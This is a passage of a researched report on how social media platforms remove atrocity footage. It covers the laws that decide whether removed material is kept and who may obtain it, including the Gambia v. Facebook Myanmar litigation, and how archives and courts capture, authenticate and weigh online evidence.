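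In January 2017, Azmat Khan said, the coalition began removing all its strike videos from YouTube. She and her colleague had saved the video of the strike on Bassim Razzo's home in time, and it became a key part of their investigation of more than 100 airstrikes. They found that the coalition was killing civilians at a much higher rate than it admitted. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, told Human Rights Watch that the coalition also pushed hard to get material linked to Islamic State taken offline. The coalition then found that it needed some of this material. At least once, it asked Airwars for an Islamic State video showing civilian harm from a coalition strike, which Airwars happened to have saved.

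After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Bellingcat used photos and videos from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and the Russian network VKontakte to trace the launcher to a Russian air defence brigade. When lawyers working on related cases asked for this material, the group's founder, Eliot Higgins, discovered that much of it had disappeared from several platforms. Human Rights Watch reported that his team spent a significant amount of time finding other copies and archived pages. The evidence was still strong enough for a Dutch trial to open in March 2020 against four men, none of whom attended. In November 2022 the court convicted three of them of murder and acquitted the fourth.

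At least some material survived in all four of these cases, but a fifth is more troubling. In January 2014 a Syrian media activist named Abdulsalam photographed the aftermath of a barrel bomb that hit a bakery in al-Bab, near Aleppo. He uploaded the pictures to Facebook within hours, partly in case he lost his camera or computer. Later that year Islamic State stormed the town, and his office burned down with his hard drive inside. Seven months after the bombing, Facebook told him that it had removed the photos because other users had complained about the gore. By then he had no other copies, The Intercept reported.

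Human Rights Watch had been investigating a pattern of helicopter attacks on bakeries in the area, but its researchers could no longer visit safely. Ole Solvang, who had worked on those attacks, never saw the pictures but said such material could become important evidence at a trial. User complaints, not an automated filter, had led to the removal, so more accurate software would not have helped. Facebook may have kept a copy for a time.

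Higgins has claimed a much larger loss on Facebook. He told The Intercept that 80% of first-hand reports of the 2013 chemical attack near Damascus had disappeared from the site. Facebook declined to answer a question about the claim. The article gives no method for the figure, so the claim deserves far less weight than Mnemonic's counts.

### Testing the removal systems

Journalists and researchers have also tried to observe removals directly. In 2023 the BBC uploaded footage of attacks on civilians in Ukraine and found that the platforms removed graphic material that could serve as evidence. The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes* (2023) reported that the BBC's main concern was that platforms can remove such footage without archiving it. An experiment like this avoids one weakness of the link counts, since the experimenter knows that the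 uploader did not take the video down. But a few uploads cannot show how often platforms remove such footage, and a new test account lacks the history and context that might persuade a reviewer to leave a video up.

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) studied posts that Facebook had removed. On 23 May 2021, just after an eleven-day war in Gaza, they published a form asking Arab users to submit such posts. They received 588 responses in two weeks and kept the 448 that included the full text and enough detail. They then hired 106 Arab annotators, without telling them that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. Ten annotators judged each post against an Arabic version of Facebook's rules.

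The annotators found no violation in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements. When asked for their own opinions, they opposed removal in 71.2% of their answers. They mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hate speech against Jews, but disagreed most about posts supporting Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups. About two thirds of the users had appealed, but only 16 of the 448 (3.6%) got the restriction on their account lifted.

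The study doesn't show that 59.4% of Facebook's Arabic removals were mistakes. The form spread from one researcher's Facebook account, and users chose which posts to submit, so people who felt wronged were more likely to respond. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. The annotators may also have disagreed with Facebook partly because they applied different rules. Facebook bans praise for organisations on its own list, including Hamas, while the annotators' guidelines described terrorist groups only in general terms.

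The study is even weaker evidence about lost atrocity footage. About 62% of the posts were text alone, and half contained eleven words or fewer. Most were opinions, prayers or slogans. The penalties may matter more for the record than the posts do, because a user penalized for a slogan can't use that account to post a video of an airstrike while the penalty lasts. Facebook barred 55% of these users from posting or commenting for a time and suspended another 9% completely.

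### Restorations and the platforms' replies

Human Rights Watch reported that Mnemonic had helped restore 650,357 pieces of content by 2020. The content showed alleged abuses, including attacks on hospitals and the use of chemical weapons. This is the best evidence that platforms wrongly removed documentation on a large scale, because the companies themselves reversed the decisions.

The count of dead links covers only what was offline at the time of the check. If all the restored items had been YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's collection, about 1.01 million of its 1.75 million videos, or 58%, would have been offline at some point. The true share is presumably lower, since the restored items came from more than one company and some may not have been in the collection. A video that is offline for a year and then restored is not in that count, but an investigator may have needed it during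 that year.

Restoration on this scale also depended on Mnemonic's lists, because the group could tell a company exactly which posts had disappeared and why they mattered. A witness without such an organisation's help can only use the ordinary appeals process.

The companies say that their rules already protect documentation. Facebook told The Intercept in 2017 that it tried to be flexible about violent content with social or documentary value. YouTube said it was committed to giving human rights activists and citizen journalists a voice. Its tools included one for blurring faces, released with the human rights group WITNESS in 2012, and Montage, developed with Higgins to help investigators analyse videos together. But exceptions and tools don't help once a reviewer or a classifier has failed to recognise a video as documentation. When the BBC asked platforms whether they were preserving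 evidence from Ukraine, TikTok gave no direct answer.

Meta has made more specific changes to its handling of Arabic. An audit it commissioned found in 2022 that it had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, as Biddle recounted. Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had been sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. It had also improved the channel through which selected civil society groups can ask for urgent review. Meta expected these changes to reduce errors but gave no figures. It decided against further work on telling users exactly how a post had broken the rules, which would have helped them appeal. These measures affect which posts stay up but don't determine how long Meta keeps copies of those it removes.

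### The effect on prosecutions

No published account appears to name a war crimes prosecution that failed because a platform had removed a video. The closest case is Sweden's conviction of the Syrian rebel Haisam Omar Sakhanh, in which the prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, relied partly on YouTube videos of the battle before the execution. The Intercept wrote that he could well have failed to convict Sakhanh if YouTube had removed them. That is plausible, but he also had the execution video and the data from Facebook. Removals in general worried Attorps professionally, but as a citizen he was "a bit relieved" that such images were out of sight.

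There is better evidence of harm at an earlier stage, during investigations. A European officer who works on war crimes told Human Rights Watch that removals had become a daily part of his job and that he was constantly finding "possible crucial evidence that is not accessible to me anymore." Because he could not view the removed material, he could not tell how important it was.

This difficulty makes the lack of a known failed case hard to interpret. If an investigator never learns that a video existed, no inquiry opens, and there is no failed prosecution to count. If an inquiry opens and then stalls, the prosecutor seldom explains publicly which missing item would have saved it. Cases reach court only when enough evidence is left, so a search of trials will tend to miss the cases that lost too much.

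There are also reasons to doubt that removals have wrecked many cases. Courts rarely depend on a single post, and other people have often filmed the same event. Archives have also filled some of the gaps. SBS reported that French authorities used Mnemonic's collection to obtain an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, over chemical attacks.

The harm from removing a video depends on what it shows. Investigators distinguish material indicating that a crime took place from linkage evidence, which connects a particular person to the crime. After an airstrike on a market, dozens of people may film the wreckage, and a court can manage without several of those videos. Footage that shows who gave an order or fired a gun is much rarer. Often the perpetrators filmed and posted it themselves, and platforms have the strongest reasons to remove that kind of video quickly. An archive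 that collects posts from journalists and rescue workers may never capture it, in which case the platform's copy could be the only one a prosecutor can obtain.

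## Laws that preserve removed material and laws that block access to it

When a platform holds the only copy of a video or message, the law largely decides whether the company must keep it and who can obtain it. US law matters most because Facebook, YouTube and X are American companies. The fullest test of that law came after Facebook removed pages run by Myanmar's army and kept copies. The company then spent three years in court over who could obtain them.

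### The copies Facebook kept

In August 2018, a year after Myanmar's army began driving more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, Facebook removed 52 pages, 18 accounts and one Instagram account, which almost 12 million people followed. In October and December it removed another 425 pages and 135 accounts, along with some groups and Instagram accounts. Many of the pages secretly belonged to the military but had names like "Beauty and Classic" and "Let's Laugh Casually". The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021) that Facebook had kept the content. The judges and lawyers called this material "deleted", although Facebook had only removed it from view, and much of the later dispute was about that difference.

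Facebook kept some of the content at the request of the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which prepares evidence for courts but cannot prosecute anyone. In August 2020 the IIMM's head, Nicholas Koumjian, said that it had still received nothing from Facebook, according to JURIST's *Facebook has not shared evidence of Myanmar crimes* (2020). Later that month Facebook announced that it had handed over data from the removed pages and accounts, as Reuters reported in *Facebook shares data on Myanmar with United Nations investigators* (2020). By December 2021 Facebook had made 13 deliveries totaling about 1.5 million pages.

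In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the IIMM used this kind of data to show who was behind the removed pages. It examined 43 of them and found thousands of hateful posts from the second half of 2017. Facebook had removed 37 of the 43 because they misrepresented who ran them. The IIMM also found that the pages often shared creators or administrators, posted from the same IP addresses, and published the same material within minutes of each other. It concluded from this that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. An archive of every post would still have lacked the administrators' accounts and the IP addresses, which only Facebook held.

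### Who can compel a company to disclose

The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide in November 2019 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states. It had to prove intent, and it believed that Myanmar's officials had revealed theirs on Facebook. In June 2020 it asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to produce the officials' public posts and private messages, and the records of its internal investigation. It applied under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which allows US courts to order people and companies to produce evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. Facebook replied that the Stored Communications Act made it illegal to hand over the posts and messages.

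Congress passed that Act in 1986 to fill a gap in the legal protection of electronic messages. It bars a company that offers a messaging service to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of messages it holds in "electronic storage". That term covers temporary copies made in transmission and copies stored "for purposes of backup protection". Exceptions permit disclosure in certain cases, such as when the sender or a recipient consents.

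US authorities can compel a company to disclose contents, usually with a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause. While they seek the warrant, they can order the company to preserve specified records for 90 days, and then for another 90. Nobody else has these powers. A party to a civil case can subpoena a company, but neither a subpoena nor an order under section 1782 overrides the ban on disclosing contents.

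Suppose a platform has removed the account of a militia commander who discussed killing prisoners in private messages. A Swedish prosecutor who wants the messages would normally send a request under a legal assistance treaty, and US officials would then apply for a warrant. Critics have repeatedly called this process unwieldy and slow, as Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley noted in Just Security's *Q&A on Court Ordering Facebook to Disclose Content on Myanmar Genocide*. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets a foreign government order an American company directly to hand over the contents of messages, but only if that government has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, but most countries do not.

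The IIMM and charities can't use either route, because they are not states. They depend on what a company is willing and legally able to hand over voluntarily. In 2020, Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had given removed content to independent groups or journalists without reposting it.

The ban covers only the contents of communications, so a company may give other account data to anyone except a US government body, which needs legal process or an exception. Facebook told the court that The Gambia could have sought such data lawfully. A company may also disclose contents with the user's consent. A witness who filmed an airstrike may gladly agree, but a commander whose account holds evidence against him has strong reason to refuse, so consent helps least with the evidence that is hardest to replace.

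### Two rulings on the same copies

On 22 September 2021 a magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, ordered Facebook to produce the removed content, both public and private. He rejected The Gambia's argument that Myanmar's officials were not "users" whom the Act protects, but he held that Facebook's copies were not in electronic storage. He reasoned that they were no longer temporary, because the messages had reached their destination, and that they were not backups, because Facebook had taken down the originals and its copies were now the only records. Techdirt's *Bizarre Magistrate Judge Ruling Says That If Facebook Deletes An Account* quotes him describing this as "storage for self-reflection, not for backup," because in his view Facebook had kept the material to study its own role in the genocide.

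Faruqui also found that even if the Act applied, its consent exception covered much of the material, because the officials had posted it publicly and wanted it to spread. He was willing to treat some private groups as public too, such as those whose administrators admitted anyone who asked. Facebook argued that the exceptions let the company choose whether to disclose. Faruqui answered that a court could compel disclosures that the Act permits.

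Facebook also suggested that The Gambia get the material from the IIMM. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, Faruqui found that this would probably not be enough, because Facebook had given the IIMM only limited public posts. He ordered Facebook to produce records of its internal investigation, except legally privileged ones, but did not require a company representative to testify.

Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Act, objected to the order's implications for everyone else, writing that "a provider can just delete your account and hand out your messages."

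The district judge, James Boasberg, took the same view on 3 December 2021 and overturned the order as it applied to private pages and messages. He started from the ordinary meaning of "backup", a copy held in case of loss. Facebook routinely kept removed content so that it could restore an account if the user's appeal succeeded, and the copies stayed on the same servers in the same format. He reasoned that a backup remains a backup after the original is gone. He also relied on a 1986 congressional report, which showed that lawmakers wanted to protect the copies a company keeps after a user deletes a message. He wrote that it would make little sense for that protection to end when the company removes the message.

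Boasberg's reading is better, because people usually make backups in case they lose the original. Faruqui's rule would also have given companies a reason not to keep copies. When Just Security asked Koenig whether Faruqui's order could lead companies to stop holding permanent records, she answered, "Absolutely." Under Boasberg's ruling, a company can keep removed private messages without having to hand them over in a case like this one. But this meant The Gambia could not get the messages for its genocide case, even though they still existed.

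Boasberg refused to reconsider in March 2022, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2022). The two sides settled their last disagreements in August 2023, as reported in Mealey's *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar's Acts Of Genocide* (2023). Boasberg knew of no earlier decision on messages that a company had itself removed, and his ruling does not bind other courts.

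### Posts that were once public

Boasberg did not decide whether the Act covers posts that anyone could once read, because Facebook had by then agreed to give The Gambia the public posts and their metadata. Twitter had taken a stricter view in 2020, when it refused to give Human Rights Watch copies of posts the group had already cited in its reports. In a 2018 case involving Facebook, California's Supreme Court held that public posts fall under the consent exception, but only if they were still public when the subpoena arrived. The ruling may therefore not help with posts that a platform has removed.

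There is a good argument for disclosing public posts that users later deleted, because anyone could lawfully have saved them while they were up, and an investigator who was a week late is asking only for the same material. But a refugee who deletes an old video to protect relatives at home has withdrawn whatever consent posting it implied, and a company that later released its copy would undo that protection.

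That objection is much weaker when the platform removed the post, because the uploader never withdrew it. A fair rule could therefore depend on who took the post down. Companies would have to record who removed each post, since outsiders usually can't tell.

Consent to publish a video also does not cover revealing the IP address it came from. The kind of data that linked 43 pages to an army could help armed forces find a witness. Koenig worried that governments would use Faruqui's reasoning against activists by claiming that their accounts were inauthentic and demanding the removed content.

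### What the posts proved

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. Solomon (2026) wrote in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* that this was the first time the court had found a state responsible for genocide. The judges examined the network of 43 pages, 36 of which had published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017. They treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent and found that, together with discriminatory laws, it had created a climate that favoured the violence.

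The Facebook material was one part of a much larger case, and the ICJ might well have found genocide without it. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court treated hate speech as one of four contextual factors bearing on intent, along with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forced displacement. It also weighed the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the scale and organisation of the operations.

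The court rejected, by fourteen votes to one, a separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. It was not satisfied that the people who wrote them had intended to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide. Private messages between the people who ran the pages might have helped show whether they had that intent. Nobody has shown publicly what the messages contain, so we cannot know whether Boasberg's ruling affected the outcome. But a law that protects private messages and not public ones will tend to hide evidence of intent, because people speak more freely in private.

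### The US system for child sexual abuse material

American law already has a system for removing harmful material and preserving it as evidence. A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit, as soon as reasonably possible. It does not have to search for this material. Human Rights Watch wrote that companies must send NCMEC a copy with all the relevant metadata, but under the statute (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), companies decide which details to include.

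The law also treats each completed report as a request to preserve its contents, so the material stays in storage even if the police have not heard of the case. The preservation period, which starts with the report, was 90 days when Human Rights Watch described the system in 2020. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended it to one year. A company may keep the material longer to help prevent child exploitation, and must store it according to a recognised cybersecurity standard.

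NCMEC is the custodian of these images. Possessing them is normally a serious crime, but according to Human Rights Watch, NCMEC has a federal right to hold them indefinitely. The Stored Communications Act makes an exception to its ban on disclosing private messages when a company includes them in a report to NCMEC. NCMEC passes reports on to police in the United States and abroad, so investigators can still use material that the public never sees.

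Human Rights Watch saw this as a model for preserving evidence of atrocities. Proposals for evidence lockers, which are restricted stores for removed material that may be evidence of serious crimes, use the same idea. The automatic trigger would work well for this evidence too, as would an exception in the Act that let companies send private content to a named custodian without the sender's consent.

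Some parts of the reporting system for child sexual abuse material would not work for war footage. Child sexual abuse material is illegal regardless of who posts it or why, so a company can often recognise it from the image alone. War footage is often lawful, and a duty to report all of it would overwhelm the custodian with news clips. A narrower duty would require companies to distinguish propaganda from documentation, which is difficult for classifiers.

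The bigger difference is who receives the reports. Someone who uploads child abuse material is usually a suspect, and the police are usually on the child's side, but someone who uploads footage of an airstrike may be a witness against the government whose police would receive the report. Reporting videos of burning Rohingya villages to the authorities in Myanmar would have exposed the people who filmed them to the perpetrators. A custodian for atrocity evidence would therefore have to refuse some governments, which NCMEC's model was not designed to do.

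### Terrorist content and privacy law in the EU

In 2020 Human Rights Watch hoped that a draft EU law would push companies towards preserving what they removed. The final version, Regulation 2021/784, has applied since June 2022. National authorities can order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. Article 6 then requires the platform to keep the content and the related data removed with it for six months. The platform may use them only for appeals against the removal and for preventing, investigating or prosecuting terrorist offences.

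Six months is short for war crimes investigations. In the simple model used earlier, where requests arrive three years after removal on average, about 15% of the items that someone eventually requests would still be stored when the request arrives. An authority or court can require the content to be kept longer while it reviews the removal, but Article 6 provides no extension for a criminal investigation, so police who need more time have to use other powers.

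The duty applies only when a platform acts on a removal order, or on the special measures required of platforms that authorities have found to be exposed to terrorist content. It does not apply when a company enforces its own rules. Footage of an air force bombing a hospital is not normally terrorist content, so the duty would not usually cover it. The regulation also exempts material shared for journalism or research, which should help to keep documentation online, but if a platform removes such material under its own rules, Article 6 does not oblige it to keep a copy.

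The EU's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits how long companies may keep data that identify people. It sets no fixed period, but a company may keep such data only as long as it needs them for a specific purpose, and people can ask it to erase their data. Both rules have exceptions for legal duties, legal claims and archiving in the public interest. Companies that cite privacy law as the reason for deleting removed content are therefore describing a real constraint, but the law does not ban them from keeping evidence.

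A company needs a reason to keep each kind of material, and the possibility that a court may ask for it in ten years is a weak reason to store millions of files that no court will ever want. A legal duty to preserve the material solves this problem by giving the company a reason. Article 6 imposes this duty for six months, after which the company must delete the material unless it has another justification for keeping it.

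Under EU Regulation 2023/1543, which applies from 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can order a company that serves the EU market to preserve specified data for an individual case, even if the data is stored outside the EU. The order lasts 60 days, with a possible extension of 30 days. Prosecutors can also order the company to produce the data, but the company can object that US law, such as the Stored Communications Act, forbids disclosure.

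### Britain's rule on a dead child's data

British law has a preservation rule that is triggered by a death. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017, and the inquest into her death did not end until September 2022. It drew heavily on data from Instagram, where she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts in her last six months. About 2,100 of them concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. A company with a short retention period could have deleted such data years before the coroner saw them.

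Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death can notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom must then order the relevant online services to keep information about the child's use of them. The order lasts a year, and Ofcom can extend it by up to six months at a time. Ofcom can separately require companies to supply information for the inquest. Parents do not get the data directly under these powers, though they may see some of it through the inquest.

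The order can't recover material that a company deleted before receiving it, so how much is preserved depends heavily on how quickly the coroner acts. In February 2026 the government announced plans to make preservation routine after a child's death, unless the child's online activity was clearly irrelevant.

Preserving a file intrudes on privacy much less than opening it does, and the British rule treats the two separately. Ofcom's order preserves the records before anyone has settled what the inquest needs. Koenig has argued for a similar division in atrocity cases. She suggested that more kinds of organisation should be able to request preservation, because investigations start late and governments are often complicit, but that access should probably stay with law enforcement and other legal investigators.

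### How the laws meet the four conditions

Of the four conditions, the laws differ mainly on two: keeping a record, and giving access to the people who need it.

| Law | What it secures | What it defeats or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Keeping, for 90 days and then another 90, if a US authority demands it; access for US authorities with a warrant | Access to private content for UN bodies, charities and most foreign courts |
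| Section 1782 | Access to evidence for foreign and international tribunals | Cannot override the Stored Communications Act; no duty to keep anything in advance |
| US child abuse reporting law | The making of a report; keeping for a year, and longer by NCMEC; access for police | Applies only to child sexual exploitation |
| EU Regulation 2021/784, Article 6 | Keeping for six months | Most war footage; removals under a company's own rules |
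| GDPR | Protection for the people in the records | Keeping without a specific purpose |
| British rule on children's data | Keeping for at least a year; access for the inquest | Anything deleted before the order |

Only the child abuse law does much to ensure that a record exists, because it requires a company to create a report when it finds such material. None of the other laws requires a platform to record that its filter blocked a war video at upload.

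The laws also do little to make a record usable as evidence. The American and European rules require secure storage, which reduces the risk of tampering, but they do not tell a company how to prove years later that a copy is genuine. This matters in the ICJ case, where Myanmar's lawyers argued that a UN body's report should not be given weight merely because the UN produced it, and that judges should examine its sources, methods, quality and access to the facts, according to Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026). The Gambia could answer partly with evidence from Meta. TRT World reported that a senior Meta executive had confirmed in an affidavit that Facebook removed several pages for promoting hatred and violence, including the page of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing.

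## How archives capture and authenticate online evidence

None of these laws settles how to prove, years later, that a saved copy is genuine. Investigators and archivists have largely worked out the methods themselves, and their common reference is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center wrote it for people who investigate atrocities using open-source information. Such information includes anything a member of the public can see, buy or request without special legal powers.

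### The Berkeley Protocol

The project began in 2009 and involved more than 150 consultations. An advance version came out in 2020 and the final edition in 2022. Before that, such investigations had no common standard, so a police unit, a UN inquiry and a charity could each save the same web page differently, and a judge had little to compare their work against.

The Protocol is guidance, not law, so a court can accept evidence from an investigator who has never read it or reject evidence from one who followed every step. Bienfait (2025) wrote in *Lessons from and for Syria* that there are still no authoritative guidelines on what the ICC requires of digital evidence. The Protocol doesn't prescribe particular software because tools change too quickly. In court, it may be most useful as a list of questions to ask the person who collected the material.

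The Berkeley Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators usually go through them more than once because their analysis leads to new searches.

### One video through the cycle

In the earlier example of the market airstrike, suppose an investigator starts looking before the platform removes the resident's clip. She searches for the names of the town and market in Arabic and English. She records her search terms, the search engines she used and how she reached the clip, but she doesn't have to log every result. She also keeps a list of local accounts to check regularly, with a reason for including each one.

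Before saving the clip, she quickly assesses whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable at first sight, whether it is likely to disappear, whether the file is safe to open, and what legal duties come with holding it. The Protocol warns against collecting too much, partly to protect people's privacy. But if a video is likely to disappear, she should save the best version she can find and look for a better one afterwards.

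She then collects the page and the clip. The table lists what the Protocol recommends saving and how each item could help later.

| What she saves | How it could help later |
|---|---|
| Web address | Identifies the exact post, so that police can ask the platform for it |
| Source code of the page | Contains details that the visible page leaves out |
| Image of the full page, with date and time | Shows what a visitor saw |
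| Video file | Gives analysts the footage itself |
| Metadata, such as the uploader's ID and the upload time | Connects the clip to an account and sets the latest time at which someone could have filmed it |
| Comments and the uploader's profile | May name the street, dispute the caption or point to other witnesses |
| Her name, her computer's IP address, any assumed identity, and the time from an accurate clock | Lets her explain the capture in court |
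| Cryptographic hash | Reveals any later change to the file |

The Protocol treats the first three items as the minimum for evidence in court, but someone could meet that minimum for a video without saving the footage.

She computes the hash as she collects the file. If she waited a week, nobody could rule out that the file had changed in the meantime. She stores this copy untouched, and analysts work on duplicates. A custody log records each step. It might show that she downloaded the file at 10:02, that an archivist copied it to another server at 11:30, and that an analyst made a working copy two days later. The Protocol repeats the standard advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Someone also has to move the files to new equipment as the old equipment becomes obsolete, which matters if the trial is 15 years away.

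Verification covers the source, the file and the content. The investigator reads the account's earlier posts to see whether its owner seems to live in the town. She also looks for older copies of the clip, but she can never be sure the oldest one she finds is the first, because the clip may have circulated in a private chat before anyone posted it publicly.

To check the location, she compares satellite images with fixed features in the clip, such as a minaret, a bend in the street and a row of shops. Satellite images can also narrow down the date. If the market roof is intact on 3 May and has collapsed by 6 May, the strike probably happened between those dates. A second video that shows the same smoke from another street would support both the place and the time.

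Shadows can help establish the time of day an image was recorded. Suppose a lamp post 3 metres high casts a shadow 4 metres long on level ground. The sun's angle above the horizon is then arctan(3/4), or about 37 degrees. The sun reaches that height twice a day, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. If an investigator overestimates the shadow's length by 10%, the result for a summer day in Syria will be off by roughly a quarter of an hour. Shadows are much less useful for finding the date, because the sun takes almost the same path on neighbouring days.

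In the analysis phase, she combines the clip with other evidence. She might map the strike alongside strikes on other markets to look for a pattern, or ask a weapons expert about the bomb fragment. If the expert names a type of bomb that only certain aircraft carry, she goes back to the first phase and searches for those aircraft.

### What a hash can prove

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash, turns any file into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The code also changes if someone cuts one frame from the market clip or alters a single pixel.

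A mismatch between the old hash and the new one doesn't show what changed or why. A decaying disk can alter one bit of a file and change its hash without visibly affecting the picture. This is one reason to keep several copies, since an undamaged one will still match. Platforms also convert videos when people upload them, so the file on the resident's phone will normally have a different hash from the one the investigator downloaded, even if nobody has tampered with either.

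A matching hash does not prove that a video is unaltered, because someone who controls both the file and the log could edit the video, compute a new hash and replace the old one. An archive can guard against this by giving the hash to an outside party on the day of capture.

Even then, the hash shows only that the file has not changed since that day. In 2019, news programmes broadcast a video that allegedly showed a Turkish attack in northern Syria, but somebody had filmed it at a gun range in Kentucky. An archive could have saved that video and its hash would still match today, but only checks on the place, time and source could expose the false caption.

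### How Mnemonic builds its archives

An investigator working on one case cannot save everything that later cases will need, so Mnemonic tries to collect material before anyone asks for it. It started its first archive, on Syria, in 2014 and has since added archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, described social media posts from the Syrian war as both a digital memory and potential evidence.

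Mnemonic's staff find much of the material through their own research and partly automate the copying. Software scrapes posts (copies them from web pages in bulk), and staff add context and make the collection searchable, according to Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power*. Mnemonic also asks the public to submit material. It gives each item a unique ID and stores it on secure servers, according to Rights CoLab. Submissions can be more valuable than scraped copies because a witness may still have the original file, with metadata that a platform would have removed.

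Mnemonic also preserves material for other investigators. In their work on Yemen, Bellingcat's researchers looked for footage and the Yemeni Archive preserved it. For each item they recorded the original link and title, along with any landmarks, weather, dialects, uniforms and weapons they could identify. Software filled in some of these fields and people filled in the rest. It helps in court that a separate organisation held the copies, because the researchers had a theory about what happened.

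*Transitional Justice in the Absence of Transition* describes the Syrian Archive as, in a way, standing in for an international judicial process. The comparison makes sense for Syria, where political deadlock has kept the ICC from investigating. But an archive doesn't hear the accused, and its choice of what to save is open to challenge. One ICC judge imagined a case where an organisation receives 15,000 videos and passes 1,000 to the prosecutor, and the defence then demands to see the rest. Archives therefore need to record what they leave out and why.

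### How international courts weigh the evidence

International criminal courts have few technical rules of evidence. *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) sets out the general test for admission, in which judges consider whether an item is relevant, how much it could help to prove (its probative value), and whether it would unfairly prejudice the trial. The market clip is relevant if the charges include the strike. Its probative value depends largely on whether it is authentic and reliable. A version edited with slow motion and mournful music might be prejudicial, because it could move the judges without adding any information about the strike.

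An item that passes this test enters the record, but the judges decide only at the end how much weight to give it. A gap in custody usually reduces that weight rather than keeping the item out. White quoted a ruling that nothing in the court's statute or rules expressly provides that missing custody information affects admissibility or probative value. Tribunals have still stressed that custody is important, particularly for digital files.

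Judges sometimes refuse to admit a video, as in the ICC trial of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, where the prosecution could not give the date or time of one of its recordings. Today ICC chambers often let the parties submit everything, then assess it in the final judgment. This saves time, but the parties may not learn until the trial is over that a video was given little weight.

National practice can be stricter. Bienfait reported that Dutch prosecutors must prove that digital material is authentic and provide a police officer's signed statement on how it was collected and preserved. In one Swedish case, the national forensic centre examined images from Facebook and concluded that nobody had manipulated them.

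### Recent rulings

Few ICC trials have relied heavily on footage that ordinary people recorded. The case against al-Werfalli ended when he died. Video helped prosecutors link Ahmad al-Mahdi to the destruction of cultural sites in Mali, but he pleaded guilty. Neither defence team tested the videos at trial.

The best recent example is the 2024 judgment against Al Hassan, the de facto chief of the Islamic police when jihadists occupied Timbuktu in 2012 and 2013. His lawyers challenged some videos that nobody had formally authenticated. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) recounts why the judges still found them reliable. A witness had recognised the places in some of the videos, and a geolocation expert independently identified the same likely locations. Another expert used metadata to establish when the files had last changed, and other videos that the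 court had authenticated showed similar scenes.

The prosecution also commissioned a detailed 3D model of Timbuktu from SITU Research. SITU Research's *ICC Digital Platform and the Al Hassan Case* describes how prosecutors placed old footage inside a model of the police headquarters, a former bank, so that everyone in court could see how well the walls matched.

In July 2025 the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic, in a case with about 943 items of Facebook material. These were mostly messages and posts, but the judges' reasoning also matters for video. Irving and Rewald (2025), in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, reported that the material came from Facebook through the Irish authorities. The judges had no reason to doubt that it was authentic, and they dismissed allegations of tampering as speculative. But they held that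 such material proves little without evidence from someone who wrote it, took part in the exchange or otherwise knows about its contents. They also would not treat an IP address alone as proof of where someone was.

An authentic file does not always prove who was responsible. In the Myanmar case, shared IP addresses helped show that a network of pages had ties to the army. A criminal court would probably want more evidence before attributing a particular post to a particular officer.

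In May 2025 a Paris court convicted Majdi N., a former spokesman for the Syrian armed group Jaysh al-Islam, of complicity in conscripting minors, among other crimes. A lawyer for the victims confronted him with a July 2015 video of children making weapons for the group and questioned him about what he had known. The video helped to test his account, though Bienfait did not say how much weight the judges gave it.

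### AI-generated fakes

After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, an AI-generated video circulated that supposedly showed underground cells in Saydnaya prison. Because real prisoners had suffered there, such a fake can deceive people who know the prison's history and later make them doubt genuine footage.

Defendants can benefit from such doubts, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Courts have so far resisted it. In the Yekatom case, the judges refused to presume that all Facebook material was unreliable just because people post false information there. In an earlier case over the conflict in Ukraine, Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The European Court of Human Rights accepted an explanation for the two versions and found that Russia had pointed only to "potential" fakery, well short of showing that the photograph was false. The court ruled against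 Russia in July 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses*, 2025).

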